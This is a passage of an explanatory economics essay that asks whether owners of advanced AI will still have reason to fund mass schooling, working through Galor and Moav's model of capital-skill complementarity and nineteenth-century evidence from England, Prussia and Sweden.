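# Will Owners of Advanced AI Have Reason to Fund Broad Human Capability?

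## What is the claim about schooling, capital and AI?

Mass schooling is basic education for nearly every child, usually in schools that the state funds or supervises. It is fairly recent, and scholars disagree about why people with money and power came to support it. In an influential paper, *Das Human-Kapital*, the economists Galor and Moav (2006) argued that industrialists backed public education because educated workers made their machines more profitable.

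Artificial intelligence raises doubt about whether that support will last. If machines can do skilled work by themselves, their owners may no longer profit from an educated population and may stop wanting to pay for one. "Owners" here means the people and firms that hold the machines, computing power and AI models and receive the income from them. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, describe this as a broken bargain. They write that education policy for decades promised secure professional work to people who collected qualifications and kept adapting to the economy, and that AI now bypasses the logic behind that promise.

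Two hundred years ago schooling was patchy, and anything beyond the rudiments was largely a privilege. Churches ran many of the schools, and children lost earnings while they were in class. Prussia had made attendance compulsory in the eighteenth century for children aged 5 to 13, but did not strictly enforce the rule. Enrolment then rose steeply. In England, according to figures that Galor and Moav collect, 11% of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school in 1855 and 74% in 1900. In France the share rose from 51% in 1850 to 86% in 1901. In the United States, most white adults could already read by 1870, and the great expansion was in secondary schooling, with enrolment in public secondary schools growing seventyfold between 1870 and 1950. Schooling expanded later in Latin America, where school fees and poor prospects of social mobility gave the poor little reason to seek it, according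 to Ewout Frankema (2009) in *The Expansion of Mass Education in Twentieth Century Latin America*. At the end of the nineteenth century the British colonies of Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago had higher primary enrolment than any independent Latin American state. Today most countries in Europe and the Americas enrol nearly all their children in primary school.

### The economic ideas

Economists call the skills, knowledge and health that make a person's work more productive "human capital". A plumber's human capital includes a good back as well as the ability to find a leak without tearing out the wall. The word "capital" fits because a skill, like a machine, takes time and money to acquire and brings a return later. But a skill can't be separated from the person who has it, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

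Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. A delivery van needs a driver, so a grocer who buys a second van has more use for licensed drivers. Two inputs are substitutes when one can take the other's place, so that more of one lowers the value of the other. A grocer who installs satellite navigation has little reason to pay extra for a driver who knows the streets well, because it is a substitute for that knowledge. The driver gains from one machine and loses from the other, so whether technology favours skilled people depends on the machine and the skill.

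Capital-skill complementarity means that more machinery raises the value of skilled workers, and more skilled workers raise the return on machinery. Where it holds, owners gain when other people learn, but no single owner will necessarily pay for the learning. If a grocer buys driving lessons for an assistant, a bakery that paid for no lessons can afford to offer the new driver a slightly better wage. The grocer foresees this and waits for the baker to do the training, and the baker waits for the same reason. This is called the free-rider problem. Each employer leaves training to the others because a trained worker can take a job elsewhere. The problem is worst for general skills such as reading, which every employer can use. James Kitson, a Leeds iron-master quoted by Galor and Moav, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who went to great trouble to found schools "would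 be doing it in order that others may reap the benefit".

Rich families could pay for schooling themselves, and had reason to, since the pupil carries the skill from job to job. A poor family had to give up the child's wages, often pay fees as well, and then wait years for the gain. It could have managed only by borrowing, but lenders had little security. A bank can seize a house or a loom when a borrower fails to repay, but it cannot seize the ability to read. Economists call this a borrowing constraint. With employers unwilling to pay and poor families unable to, people get less schooling than would be worth its cost. Public funding solves both problems. A tax makes every employer contribute, including those who would have waited for another employer to do the training, and poor families no longer need a loan.

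### The argument in four steps

The worry about AI puts these ideas together with a claim about history and a claim about power:

1. Elites backed mass schooling because skilled workers raised the return on their capital.
2. Advanced AI replaces skill instead of needing it.
3. No other motive for funding people is strong enough to take that one's place.
4. People who are not needed lose bargaining power, and so cannot insist on being funded.

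If all four hold, the owners of advanced AI will have no sufficient reason to fund broad human capability, and nobody else will be able to make them. Broad human capability means skill, health and independent judgement spread across the whole population, not only among a small elite. An owner who still needs a few thousand brilliant engineers has a reason to fund a few excellent universities, and perhaps a search for talent, but not obviously every village school.

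Any of the four steps can fail. The first is a claim about past motives. Churches, kings and generals also had uses for schools, and if industrialists merely went along with them, AI removes a motive that never mattered much. The motive that started a school system also need not be the one that keeps it going, since parents and teachers now have their own stake in it and many of them vote. The argument holds only if schools are still funded today because skilled workers are profitable.

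Whether AI replaces skill depends partly on how capable it becomes. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task at human level or above, including tasks that now require higher education. Such AI could do nearly all the mental work that schools prepare people for. People have more choice about whether less capable AI replaces skill. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes AI that automates human labour from AI that augments people by making them more productive or letting them do new things. He thinks an unfettered market will put too much effort into automation and too little into augmentation.

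Replacing workers on a large scale would also break a long pattern. For more than a century, the American economy adapted to new technology by demanding more education, as Matt Barnum recounts in Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs*. Barnum leaves open that demand for education may rise again, for instance if educated workers can make the best use of AI. Owners could act before this is known. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the mere expectation of capable AI can draw investment away from human capital.

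The claim that no other motive would suffice is hard to establish, because a single sufficient motive would disprove it. Possible motives include religion, national unity, military strength, fear of unrest and generosity. But a real motive may still not be enough. A government that wants loyal citizens, for example, might fund six years of primary school and no further education.

Bargaining power is what a group can obtain because others would lose something if it stopped cooperating. Train drivers have this power because a strike disrupts the whole city. If the trains drove themselves, hardly anybody would notice if the same people stopped working. Brynjolfsson links this power to useful knowledge being inseparable from the person who holds it, which is also why a bank could not take it as security for a loan. When the knowledge is in a machine, the power goes to the machine's owner. But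 people also have power through votes, legal rights, property and numbers. If they keep those, they can go on demanding schools and clinics whether or not the owners see any profit in them, and the owners' motives matter much less.

### Who pays, who decides and who gains

That owners gained from schools does not mean that they paid for them or got them built. Taxpayers, parents or parishioners may pay for a school, while a parliament, town council or bishop may decide whether to open it and what it teaches. The gains go partly to the pupils and partly to their later employers, with some going to neighbours and the state.

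Nineteenth-century countries mixed these roles in many ways. The education historian Westberg finds that European school acts of the period set up schools with varied sources of revenue, under local bodies such as churches, municipalities or several organisations at once. In eighteenth-century Prussia the crown required children to attend school, but landlords were hard to tax for this purpose, and lack of money weakened enforcement. In the United States, local communities both started and funded their schools. Employers there faced the grocer's problem, because a graduate could move to another county and work for someone who had contributed nothing. Galor and Moav conclude that American capitalists therefore had only limited reason to lobby for schools or help fund them.

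Governments pay most of the cost of education today. In the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, governments spent an average of $12,438 per student on education below university level in 2022, according to the OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance*. Private and foreign sources added $1,088, so about 92% of the money was public. Universities and other tertiary institutions rely more on private money. They receive $6,343 per student from private sources and $15,102 from governments, and the government figure includes spending on research. In the median country, households pay a quarter of the total cost of education, according to SCOPE's *Finance*, a page on the data site of UNESCO's Global Education Monitoring Report. The household share is larger in poorer countries. It is 44% in lower-middle-income countries and 20% in high-income ones. Government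 money comes mainly from taxes, even in low-income countries that receive a lot of aid.

In a typical rich democracy, an elected government decides how to fund schools and taxpayers share the cost, so schooling doesn't depend directly on whether the owners of data centres want educated neighbours. Their interests affect it indirectly, through taxes. They might accept those taxes or spend money and influence to lower them, and they might be able to avoid them by moving profits, machines or themselves to a country that taxes them less. Both possibilities matter more if AI shifts income from wages to owners, because a government that can no longer raise much from people's pay has to raise more from the owners or spend less.

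### Job skills and wider capability

So far "funding people" has covered two different things, which the economist Sen (1997) separates in *Human Capital and Human Capability*. Human capital, in the usual narrow sense, is what people's skill, knowledge and effort add to output. Human capability concerns the lives people are able to lead and the choices really open to them. Sen gives the example of a person whose education brings no extra income but who may still gain from being able to read, communicate and argue, from making more informed choices, and from being taken more seriously by others. Sen adds that capability changes society, for instance when basic education improves public debate.

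Much of what schools and clinics provide serves both purposes. Literacy helps people work and vote, and good health helps them work and raise children. But employers, rulers, parents and voters can have different reasons for paying for these services. An employer profits from a welder's skill but may gain nothing from the welder's ability to follow a budget debate, and may dislike the welder being able to organise a union or argue for higher taxes on firms. Rulers, too, can want a literate and obedient population without wanting people to judge for themselves. A parent or voter may care about a child's health and independence of mind regardless of what the labour market rewards.

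While industry needed literate workers, teaching job skills also developed, without extra funding, some of people's wider capability to judge, argue and take part in politics. If owners stop needing the job skills, the wider capability will need backers who want it for its own sake or for some use other than profit. Enrolment figures might not show its loss, since a state could keep every child in school to maintain order or loyalty and teach very little that develops it.

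## Why would owners of capital pay for other people's schooling?

In Galor and Moav's mathematical model, owners of capital feel no generosity towards workers and don't fear revolt. They pay for schools only when doing so makes them richer than buying more machines would. The model includes job skills but not wider capability.

### When a school is worth more than a machine

People in the model live for two periods. As children they acquire skill and may inherit wealth. As adults they work, spend some of their income and may leave the rest to their one child. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or invest, and the amount it makes is

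Y = A · K^α · H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is the total skill of the workforce, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. Under it, capital and skill are always complements. When firms compete for capital and workers, owners of capital earn the fraction α of output and workers earn the rest, however much capital or skill the economy has. If α is one third, owners get a third of output whether the economy is poor or rich.

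In Galor and Moav's model, all investment comes out of total inherited wealth, B. A government taxes a fraction τ of it to fund schools and the rest becomes physical capital, so spending on schools reduces physical capital by the same amount. With each generation's size set at one for simplicity, spending per child is e = τB and the remaining capital is K = (1 − τ)B.

A child who gets no schooling still grows up with one unit of skill, enough for simple work. Spending e pounds on the child's schooling raises that to h(e) units, where h(0) = 1. The first pound adds skill at the rate γ = h′(0), and each further pound spent on the same child adds a little less.

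Suppose the government moves one more pound from machines to schools. Workers gain h′(e) units of skill. Each unit earns the wage w, and under competition w is also what the unit adds to output. Against this, the economy loses R, the return that the pound would have brought as capital. The move raises output as long as w·h′(e) is larger than R, so output is highest when the tax reaches the point at which

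w · h′(e) = R

If even the first pound falls short, so that w·γ is no larger than R, the best tax is zero. To see when that happens, write k for capital per unit of skill, K/H. The production function gives w = (1 − α)A·k^α and R = αA·k^(α−1). Divide R by w and the technology level cancels, which leaves α/((1 − α)k). The first pound of schooling is worth more than a pound of machinery only if this is smaller than γ, which means only if

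k > α / ((1 − α)γ)

Below this threshold, owners don't want to pay for schools, because machines are so scarce that another one earns more than schooling would add. As owners keep investing, there is less skill available per machine, so the return on each new machine falls and the wage for skill rises. Eventually a pound spent on schooling earns more than a pound spent on machines. Galor and Moav associate the early stage with the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, when illiterate workers could operate the existing machines. Better teaching makes γ larger and lowers the threshold, so a country with good schools would reach it sooner.

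### An example with numbers

Let A = 1, α = 1/3 and h(e) = 1 + ln(1 + e), where ln is the natural logarithm. The units are arbitrary, and a larger A would raise every income by the same proportion. The first unit of spending adds skill at the rate γ = 1, so the threshold is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5.

With inherited wealth of 0.4, the economy is below the threshold. A unit of capital earns 0.61, while schooling would add skill worth only 0.49 per unit spent, even at the start. Owners therefore want no schools, and a 10% tax to fund them would reduce output from 0.737 to 0.730.

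With wealth of 2 and still no schools, capital earns only 0.21 per unit, while schooling would at first add 0.84 per unit. The best tax is now about 35%. It puts 0.70 into schools, which raises each worker's skill from 1 to 1.53, and leaves 1.30 as capital. Owners have about a third less capital, but each unit earns 0.37 instead of 0.21, so their income from it rises 15%, from 0.42 to 0.48. Wages also rise 15%.

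| | Wealth 0.4, no tax | Wealth 2, no tax | Wealth 2, 35% tax | Wealth 2, 60% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Skill | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| Output | 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Owners' income from capital | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wages | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The best tax depends on how quickly the gains from schooling diminish. Lecture notes titled *Galor and Moav (2006)* work through the model with h(e) = 1 + e/(1 + e), under which schooling can never quite double a person's skill. The threshold is again 0.5 when α is one third, because the first lessons raise skill just as much. But at wealth of 2 the best tax is only 25%.

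### Why owners and workers want the same tax

Workers in the model inherit nothing at first, so owners pay the whole tax. Even so, owners and workers prefer the same tax rate, because each person's income is a fixed share of output. Wages are always the fraction 1 − α of output, and someone who inherited a tenth of the wealth always receives a tenth of the income that goes to capital. The tax doesn't change these shares, because it takes the same proportion of every inheritance. Everyone is therefore best off at the tax rate that maximizes output.

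At a tax of 60%, for instance, workers would be better schooled but have fewer machines to work with, and wages would fall from 0.97 to 0.91. Owners also could not easily have made workers pay for the schools instead. Galor and Moav point out that workers lived close to subsistence, and that people need food and health to learn and work.

In this model, workers don't need a vote or a strike to get schools. Galor and Moav conclude that whoever held power, under any political system, would choose the same tax. This holds only while the interests of owners and workers coincide, and once they diverge, the choice depends on who holds power.

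### Why the schools are public and open to everyone

Because of the free-rider problem, a firm in the model earns nothing extra by training its own workers. Owners benefit only because a more skilled workforce raises the return on capital throughout the economy, and each owner's share of that benefit depends on how much capital they hold.

In the example where wealth is 2 and there are no schools, an owner with one hundredth of the capital gives up a return of 0.21 for each unit they put into schooling and gets back less than 0.01 through the higher return on the rest of their capital. If a tax makes all owners pay together, the first sums moved into schools raise output by 0.63 per unit, even after the loss of machinery, and owners as a group receive a third of that.

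James Kitson, the Leeds iron-master who raised this problem before the parliamentary committee on scientific instruction, favoured technical education but thought the question so extensive that "individual manufacturers are not able to grapple with it". In 1861 the elder James Kitson employed 1,100 men and boys in engineering and another 450 in iron, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. Even a firm of that size couldn't count on keeping the people it taught. The pottery firm Mintons had once guaranteed the local art school's losses, but it cut its support to £50 a year because it thought it was unfair to pay for teaching other firms' workers.

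Employers did teach workers how to do their jobs. According to Hansard, the MP who proposed the committee in March 1868 distinguished technical education in schools from technical education in factories, and thought British factory instruction was at least as good as any in the world. The theory can explain this difference, because knowing how to use one firm's machines is less valuable to a rival than knowing arithmetic.

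Owners have reason to fund schooling through taxes because families cannot borrow for it. In the example with wealth of 2, the first unit of schooling adds 0.84 to a child's future wage, while a lender can earn only 0.21 by investing in another machine. The family and the lender would both gain from a loan if the lender could be sure of repayment. Families would then borrow until schooling and machinery earned the same return, and owners would have a skilled workforce without any tax.

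Some families did have credit or savings. The Spectator's *The Select Committee on Scientific Instruction* (1868), an article on the committee's report, noted that some paid hundreds of guineas to place a son with an engineering firm. It argued that these families could also afford scientific training, and that there was no use in giving it to them for free. The article still ranked efficient elementary instruction first among the reforms needed.

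Owners gain most from spreading schooling widely because each additional year adds less to a person's skill. A child who can't read gains more from a year of lessons than a child who has already had ten. Suppose the school budget of 0.70 went to only one child in ten. Each of these children would reach 3.08 units of skill, but the others would stay at 1, and average skill would be 1.21 instead of 1.53. Output would be 1.24, less than the 1.26 the economy makes with no schools.

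That calculation assumes that all children are equally able and that a unit of skill is equally useful whoever has it. If an engine works only when one very skilled person designs it, owners have more reason to fund an elite. Galor and Moav have a further argument for universal schooling that allows for differences in talent. Nobody knows in advance which children will make good foremen or managers, so teaching all of them gives industry a wider choice. The 1868 committee agreed, according to The Spectator, but it found scientific knowledge essential to workmen only in certain trades. The need for foremen is therefore a much stronger reason to teach every child to read than to give every child a long education.

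### How the class divide closes

Workers in the model start without capital because they can't afford to save. Families leave money to their children only when their income passes a threshold, which Galor and Moav call θ, and they leave a fixed fraction of the income above it. Owners start above this threshold, so for several generations they invest while workers spend all their wages, and the two classes persist.

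Schooling can lift wages above θ. If θ is 0.9 in the example, a worker without schooling earns 0.84 and leaves nothing to their child. A worker with schooling earns 0.97 and leaves part of the 0.07 above θ, so their child earns a return on a little capital as well as a wage.

By then all children get the same schooling and can earn the same wage, so the classes differ only in what they inherit. Each family passes on only part of the return on its wealth. If an extra 100 inherited by one generation becomes an extra 50 for the next, it becomes 25 for the one after. Galor and Moav prove that in the long run an inherited lead must keep shrinking like this, until the descendants of owners and workers have the same income.

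Owners thus pay for schooling that will end their families' privileged position. Galor and Moav acknowledged this in a 2001 version of the paper, where they wrote that public education would ultimately undermine the owners' "position in the social ladder". The owners in the model still benefit, because they care only about their own spending and what they leave to their child, and schools increase both. The model gives no value to social rank, which a real mill owner might have cared about.

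The closing of the divide depends on more assumptions than the tax does. If technology is not productive enough, the economy can settle at a point where everyone has the same education and wage but only the old owning families hold capital. Galor and Moav also acknowledge that, without education reform, technical progress might eventually have ended the divide by raising wages enough for workers to save, though this would have taken longer.

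Dutt and Veneziani (2017), in *Education and 'Human Capitalists' in a Classical-Marxian Model of Growth and Distribution*, start from different assumptions than Galor and Moav and get a less equal outcome. In their model, some workers are always unemployed, and the low-skilled wage depends on the relative strength of workers and firms. The government taxes profits to pay for education. Education turns some low-skilled workers into high-skilled ones, who earn more, save, and come to own capital, while the remaining low-skilled workers save nothing. Expanding education can raise growth and shift income between the classes, but it need not change the basic features of capitalism. The comparison shows how much Galor and Moav's more equal outcome depends on every child getting the same schooling and every adult finding work at a wage that reflects their skill.

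### Class struggle and the fear of revolution

Karl Marx also expected the rate of profit to fall as capital accumulated. In the Marxist account, as Galor and Moav summarise it, owners then exploit workers harder, until the struggle between them ends class society. Galor and Moav agree that accumulation puts pressure on profits. In the example, the return on capital drops from 0.61 to 0.21 as wealth grows from 0.4 to 2. But owners can respond by making workers more skilled, which brings the return back up to 0.37. Galor and Moav argue that Marx thought the struggle was inevitable because he underrated how much skill would come to contribute to production.

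More recent economists also start from this conflict, but in their accounts the elite acts to avert it. Acemoglu and Robinson, whom Galor and Moav cite, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to commit themselves to future redistribution. Other writers whom Galor and Moav discuss treat schools as a way to discourage theft or preserve the social order. On this view, owners pay for schools to keep the peace, and would continue only while they felt threatened.

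If schools are a concession, the conflict over them is between the elite and the masses. In Galor and Moav's theory, industrialists and workers both favor public schooling, and the likely opponents are landowners. Galor, Moav and Vollrath, in *Inequality and Growth*, explain that skill raises the return on land less than the return on machines, and that concentrated landownership delays public education. Farm workers with some schooling may also leave. Frederick II of Prussia worried in 1779 that people who learned too much would "run off to the cities" to become secretaries.

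The timing should also differ, with concessions following unrest and schools funded for profit following industry's need for skill. Galor and Moav test the second prediction using MPs' votes on the 1902 Balfour Act, an English education reform. An owner could both want skilled workers and fear a riot, so evidence for one motive doesn't rule out the other.

Schooling might even make owners less secure. Galor and Moav cite Bourguignon and Verdier's model, in which educated people take more part in politics. The elite may then refuse to subsidise schools even though skilled workers would benefit the whole economy. For example, an owner might gain 15% from better workers but lose more than that when those workers vote for higher taxes. Owners in Galor and Moav's own model don't face this risk because the government can spend tax money only on schools.

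### What the result depends on

The agreement over the tax depends on that restriction on the government. Galor and Moav acknowledge that if the government could also transfer money from rich to poor, the classes would want different tax rates. Workers might then favour a tax well above the rate that maximises output, because the transfers could more than make up for lower wages.

The agreement also depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula. In this formula, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is exactly one, so the shares of income going to owners and workers never change. If the elasticity is below one, meaning replacement is hard, additional skill raises the owners' share and they want a higher school tax than workers do. If it is above one, as it might be when machines can do skilled work, workers want the higher tax.

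Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole are below one. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2020), in *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, cite a survey that put it between 0.4 and 0.6, and later studies that found 0.84 and a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Another study found a value well above one, but Grossman and Helpman's team show that such estimates can be too high when they leave out rising education. So with past technology, owners may have had more reason to want schools than the Cobb-Douglas version implies.

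Grossman and colleagues also use a stricter definition of capital-skill complementarity, which Galor and Moav's formula does not meet. Under this definition, more capital must raise the value of skill relative to that of raw labour. In the formula, someone with 1.53 units of skill does the work of 1.53 people who never went to school, so new machines raise the pay of schooled and unschooled workers in the same proportion. Owners need more labour for each machine, and they could get it from unschooled immigrants as well as from schools. Such immigrants would be a poor replacement if the machines required people who could read technical drawings, so stricter complementarity would give owners a stronger motive to fund schooling.

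Galor and Moav rule out immigration by assuming a closed economy, where neither workers nor capital cross the border. They justify this partly by noting that nineteenth-century Europe was losing workers to America, which made labour scarcer at home. But British owners also sent a great deal of capital abroad, and Galor and Moav concede that this could have reduced owners' need for skilled workers at home. In the worked example, owners who pay for schools end up with 0.48 on an inheritance of 2, or about 0.24 per unit. If they could avoid the tax by investing abroad, they would be better off doing so at any return above 0.24.

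## Did industrialists back mass schooling because they needed skills?

If Galor and Moav's model describes real mill owners, England should have industrialised for some decades with few schools, then built more when its machines began to need literate workers, whether or not those workers could vote. The dates fit this fairly well, but they also fit other explanations, so it matters how particular groups of owners acted when they could fund or block schools.

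### What came first in England

In 1841, about eighty years into the Industrial Revolution, only 4.9% of male workers and 2.2% of female workers held jobs that strictly required literacy, according to figures that Galor and Moav take from the historian David Mitch. Most people learnt their skills at work. But some employers wanted literate workers. Alexander Galloway, a master-engineer who ran his business by drawings and written descriptions, reported in 1824 that he had little use for a man who couldn't read and write. From the 1850s, job advertisements asked for literacy more often.

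Mass schooling came later, with primary enrolment rising from 11% in 1855 to only 25% in 1870, then to 74% in 1900. The steepest part of the rise followed the Education Act of 1870, which made the state responsible for ensuring that every child could get elementary schooling. MPs were thinking about industry at the time. Britain had won most of the prizes at the Great Exhibition of 1851, but it dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of manufactures at the Paris Exhibition of 1867. Lyon Playfair, one of the jurors, pointed out that France, Prussia and other rivals had good systems of industrial education and England had none. W. E. Forster, the minister behind the 1870 Act, told the Commons that "upon the speedy provision of elementary education depends our industrial prosperity".

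A rival explanation is that workers won the vote and then used it to get mass schooling. Galor and Moav reject this because schooling spread first. Working-class voters did not form the majority in all urban counties until the Reform Act of 1884, and by then more than half of children were already in primary school. Enrolment grew fastest around then and more slowly afterwards. In France, too, the share of children in primary school had doubled and passed one half before 1848, when nearly all men gained the vote. Workers' votes may have changed who paid for schooling, since most English elementary schools stopped charging fees only in 1891.

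This is good evidence that a working-class majority was not the cause. It is weaker evidence that industrialists were, because others also wanted the 1870 Act. *Landed elites and education provision in England* (Goñi, 2023) describes the main motive as the demand of industrialists and trade unions for educated workers, but also lists other supporters. Some Liberals wanted to educate the men who had gained the vote in 1867. Nonconformists (Protestants outside the Church of England) wanted schools that the Church did not control.

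The enrolment figures may also exaggerate how much changed. Galor and Moav put literacy among men at 65% in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, which is very high for a country where about one child in ten went to school. Many children probably learnt to read in places the figures leave out.

The wage evidence is also inconclusive. A shortage of skilled workers should have raised skilled pay relative to unskilled pay, but the gap stayed fairly steady. Galor and Moav reply that the new schools were increasing the supply of educated workers just as demand for them grew. That is plausible, but if it is right, we can't use pay to confirm that employers' demand rose.

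### The vote on the Balfour Act

Galor and Moav tested this more directly using votes on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. The Commons had held its final votes on earlier education bills by voice, so nobody knows how each MP voted, but in 1902 it recorded individual votes. If Parliament passed the reform because industry needed skills, MPs from counties with more skill-intensive employment should have been more likely to support it.

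Of 562 MPs, 221 voted for the Act, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. Galor and Moav analysed the 455 Liberals and Conservatives for whom they had full data, using an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes with a natural order (here no, abstain and yes). The model places each MP on a hidden scale from opposition to support and estimates how far each characteristic moves an MP along it. The t-ratio compares an estimate with its uncertainty, and a value of about 2 or more usually means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

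| What the model takes into account | Coefficient on skill-intensive employment | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head in the county | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| Also the share of nonconformists | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Also whether the county is in Scotland or Wales | 4.26 | 3.20 |
| Also the MP's party | 2.62 | 1.93 |
| Also the share of people in towns | 2.62 | 1.94 |

The link between skill-intensive employment and MPs' positions on the scale remains at every step, but controlling for party weakens it considerably. The coefficient falls to less than half its initial value and is then significant only at the 10% level. The link is also small compared with the effect of party. Ten percentage points more skill-intensive employment would move an MP about 0.26 points along the scale, while being a Conservative instead of a Liberal moved an MP 1.74 points.

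Galor and Moav argue that skill-intensive industry influenced MPs' votes on schooling partly through party. Each extra percentage point of skill-intensive employment was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance that a county's MP was a Liberal. If voters in these counties chose Conservatives because they wanted better schools, controlling for party hides part of the effect. But they could have chosen Conservatives for many reasons unconnected with schools. A second check gives the theory more support. Industrial employment did not predict how MPs voted on an income tax bill in the same year, so MPs from industrial counties were not simply voting alike on everything.

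The vote is still a poor measure of what industrialists wanted. The Act gave the Church of England a role in state education, which nonconformists resented, so an MP with nothing against secondary education could have voted no because he disliked Anglican schools. Two in five MPs abstained, but Galor and Moav count anyone missing from the lists as an abstainer, including any supporter who was ill that day.

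The "skill-intensive" category is also a problem because it includes not only mechanical and electrical engineering but also shops and other distributive trades, banking, insurance, the professions and a miscellaneous group. A county with many bank clerks and almost no factories could therefore score high. Clerks and shopkeepers might well have wanted a secondary school for their own children, and their MP may have been responding to them. Voting also cost the MP no money, so the vote doesn't show that any factory owner was willing to pay.

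### Landowners and the school tax

Galor and Moav expect landowners to resist schooling, and the evidence on landowners does include how much money was raised for schools. The 1870 Act set up local School Boards with the power to tax property and build schools, and Goñi collected the tax rates that 1,387 of them set between 1873 and 1878. He measured land concentration by the average acreage of the great landowning peers whose seats lay within 25 miles of each board. School tax rates were 8% lower where land concentration was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. Counties with more concentrated land also had fewer teachers, and their children were less likely to pass the national examinations in reading, writing and arithmetic.

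Landowners had several ways to hold the tax down. Only people who paid at least £10 a year in rent or owned land worth that much could vote for the Boards, and the voting system favoured candidates backed by a great landowner. People who had opposed having a Board at all gained control of some rural Boards. Landowners also gave money to Anglican schools to reduce the district's need for a Board school, but these gifts did not make up the difference.

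Two of Goñi's findings suggest that landowners were protecting their supply of labour. First, the link between concentrated land and low spending was stronger near large towns, which could draw farm workers away. Second, families in counties with concentrated land wanted schooling no less than families elsewhere. Goñi used a national grant that abolished most school fees in 1891 to estimate how strongly enrolment depended on price, and found almost the same effect in both groups of counties.

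Counties with many great estates might still have differed in some other way that kept school taxes low. To address this, Goñi looked at how land was distributed after the Norman conquest of 1066, when 190 nobles received more than half the land in England. School taxes in the 1870s were lower where the conquest had left land in fewer hands, even after he adjusted for soil, climate, population and distance from industrial centres. He avoids calling his estimates causal.

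Landowners' resistance to schooling does not prove that industrialists pushed for it, but the timing of that resistance fits the theory well. Goñi cites research by Clark and Gray that found landownership made little difference to literacy in England between 1815 and 1845. Landowners seem to have become an obstacle only when industry began to compete for schooled workers. Another finding complicates the Balfour Act test. Landowners who held local office or a seat in Parliament had more influence over school taxes, and this extra influence came entirely from Conservatives. A generation later, nearly all the Conservative MPs who voted on the Balfour Act supported it, so their votes are poor evidence of a general enthusiasm for state schools.

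### Prussian estates and the end of serfdom

Prussia had large estates too, and their effect on schooling faded over the nineteenth century. *Landownership Concentration and the Expansion of Education* (Cinnirella and Hornung, 2013) compares counties at five dates between 1816 and 1896. In 1816, a county with one standard deviation more large estates had enrolment 0.34 standard deviations lower. The difference was 0.29 in 1864 and 0.09 in 1886. The later censuses defined a large estate differently, so comparisons over time need some caution.

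Serfdom, rather than landowners' wish for low taxes, probably explains the Prussian pattern. Noble landowners were exempt from school taxes until 1906, so they had little to save by underfunding schools, and counties with large estates had no fewer schools or teachers per child. But peasants in the east owed their lord labour, and their children often had to work for him too. In 1773 a parish priest in East Prussia complained that this work kept children out of school even in winter. By the middle of the nineteenth century, enrolment was higher in counties where more peasants had bought their freedom from these duties. Cinnirella and Hornung found that enrolment was not clearly higher where peasants had come to own their land but still owed labour.

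So Prussian landowners held schooling back mainly by controlling the people who would have used it. Cinnirella and Hornung suggest that this control weakened as peasants became free and as the nobility itself invested in industry. They also find that industrial employment was associated with higher enrolment from 1849, and much more clearly from 1886, roughly when Galor and Moav's theory predicts.

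Prussia abolished serfdom in law in 1807, but most peasants still had to negotiate with their lords for release from labour duties, and this took decades. In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, Ashraf, Cinnirella, Galor and colleagues (2024) argue that lords had more reason to agree if they also owned industrial capital. A lord can force a serf to dig, but it is much harder to force someone to take care over a delicate task, because fear makes people clumsy and a supervisor can't watch every worker.

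Their model uses the same production function as Galor and Moav's, but with workers' effort in place of schooling. A lord who keeps serfs takes all the output except what the serfs need to live on, and the serfs do no more than they must. A lord who frees them receives only capital's share of output, but output is larger because free workers keep what they earn and so try harder. Suppose capital's share is a third and subsistence takes half of what serfs produce. The lord then gains from freeing the serfs if output rises by more than half. The extra effort is worth more when the lord owns more machinery.

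Ashraf and colleagues used water mills, which only the landed elite owned, as a measure of such capital. In counties with more mills per person in 1819, a larger share of serfs gained their freedom between 1821 and 1848, and they paid less for it. The lower price suggests that the lords themselves were willing to free them. If serfs had just been keener to leave, perhaps because there were good jobs in a nearby town, lords could have charged them more.

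This supports the broad idea behind Galor and Moav's theory, that owners will give something up when their capital requires better work from other people. But it concerns freedom and effort, and isn't direct evidence about who would pay for a school. The bargain was also easier for a lord, who received compensation for freeing a serf, than for an industrialist who supported a school tax, who had to pay it and wait years for the children to grow up. The team does find more schooling later in the century in counties that had freed their serfs faster. It makes sense that families would invest more in a child's skills once nobody else could take the proceeds.

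### Sweden, where landowners spent more

The pattern in Sweden is nearly the reverse of the English one. Andersson and Berger (2019), in *Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth-century Sweden*, collected data on school spending and voting rights for more than 2,000 local governments. Places under landed elites spent substantially more on elementary schools than places where more people shared power. This was true even where a single landowner could legally decide everything. Places under landed elites also spent more than those run by capitalists, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

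Swedish local elections gave people votes in proportion to their income and property, so it is unusually easy to see who held power. *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden* (Andersson and Berger, 2016), an earlier version of the study, covers 1,150 rural municipalities in the early 1870s. In about half of them, at least one voter held more than a tenth of all the votes, and these municipalities spent 43% more per taxpayer on primary schooling than the rest. Part of the gap arose because they were richer, but a smaller gap remained after Andersson and Berger controlled for land values, income and the share of people who could vote. Spending was lower where more people had a vote. Most peasants had opposed the 1842 law that required a school in every parish, because they feared the taxes.

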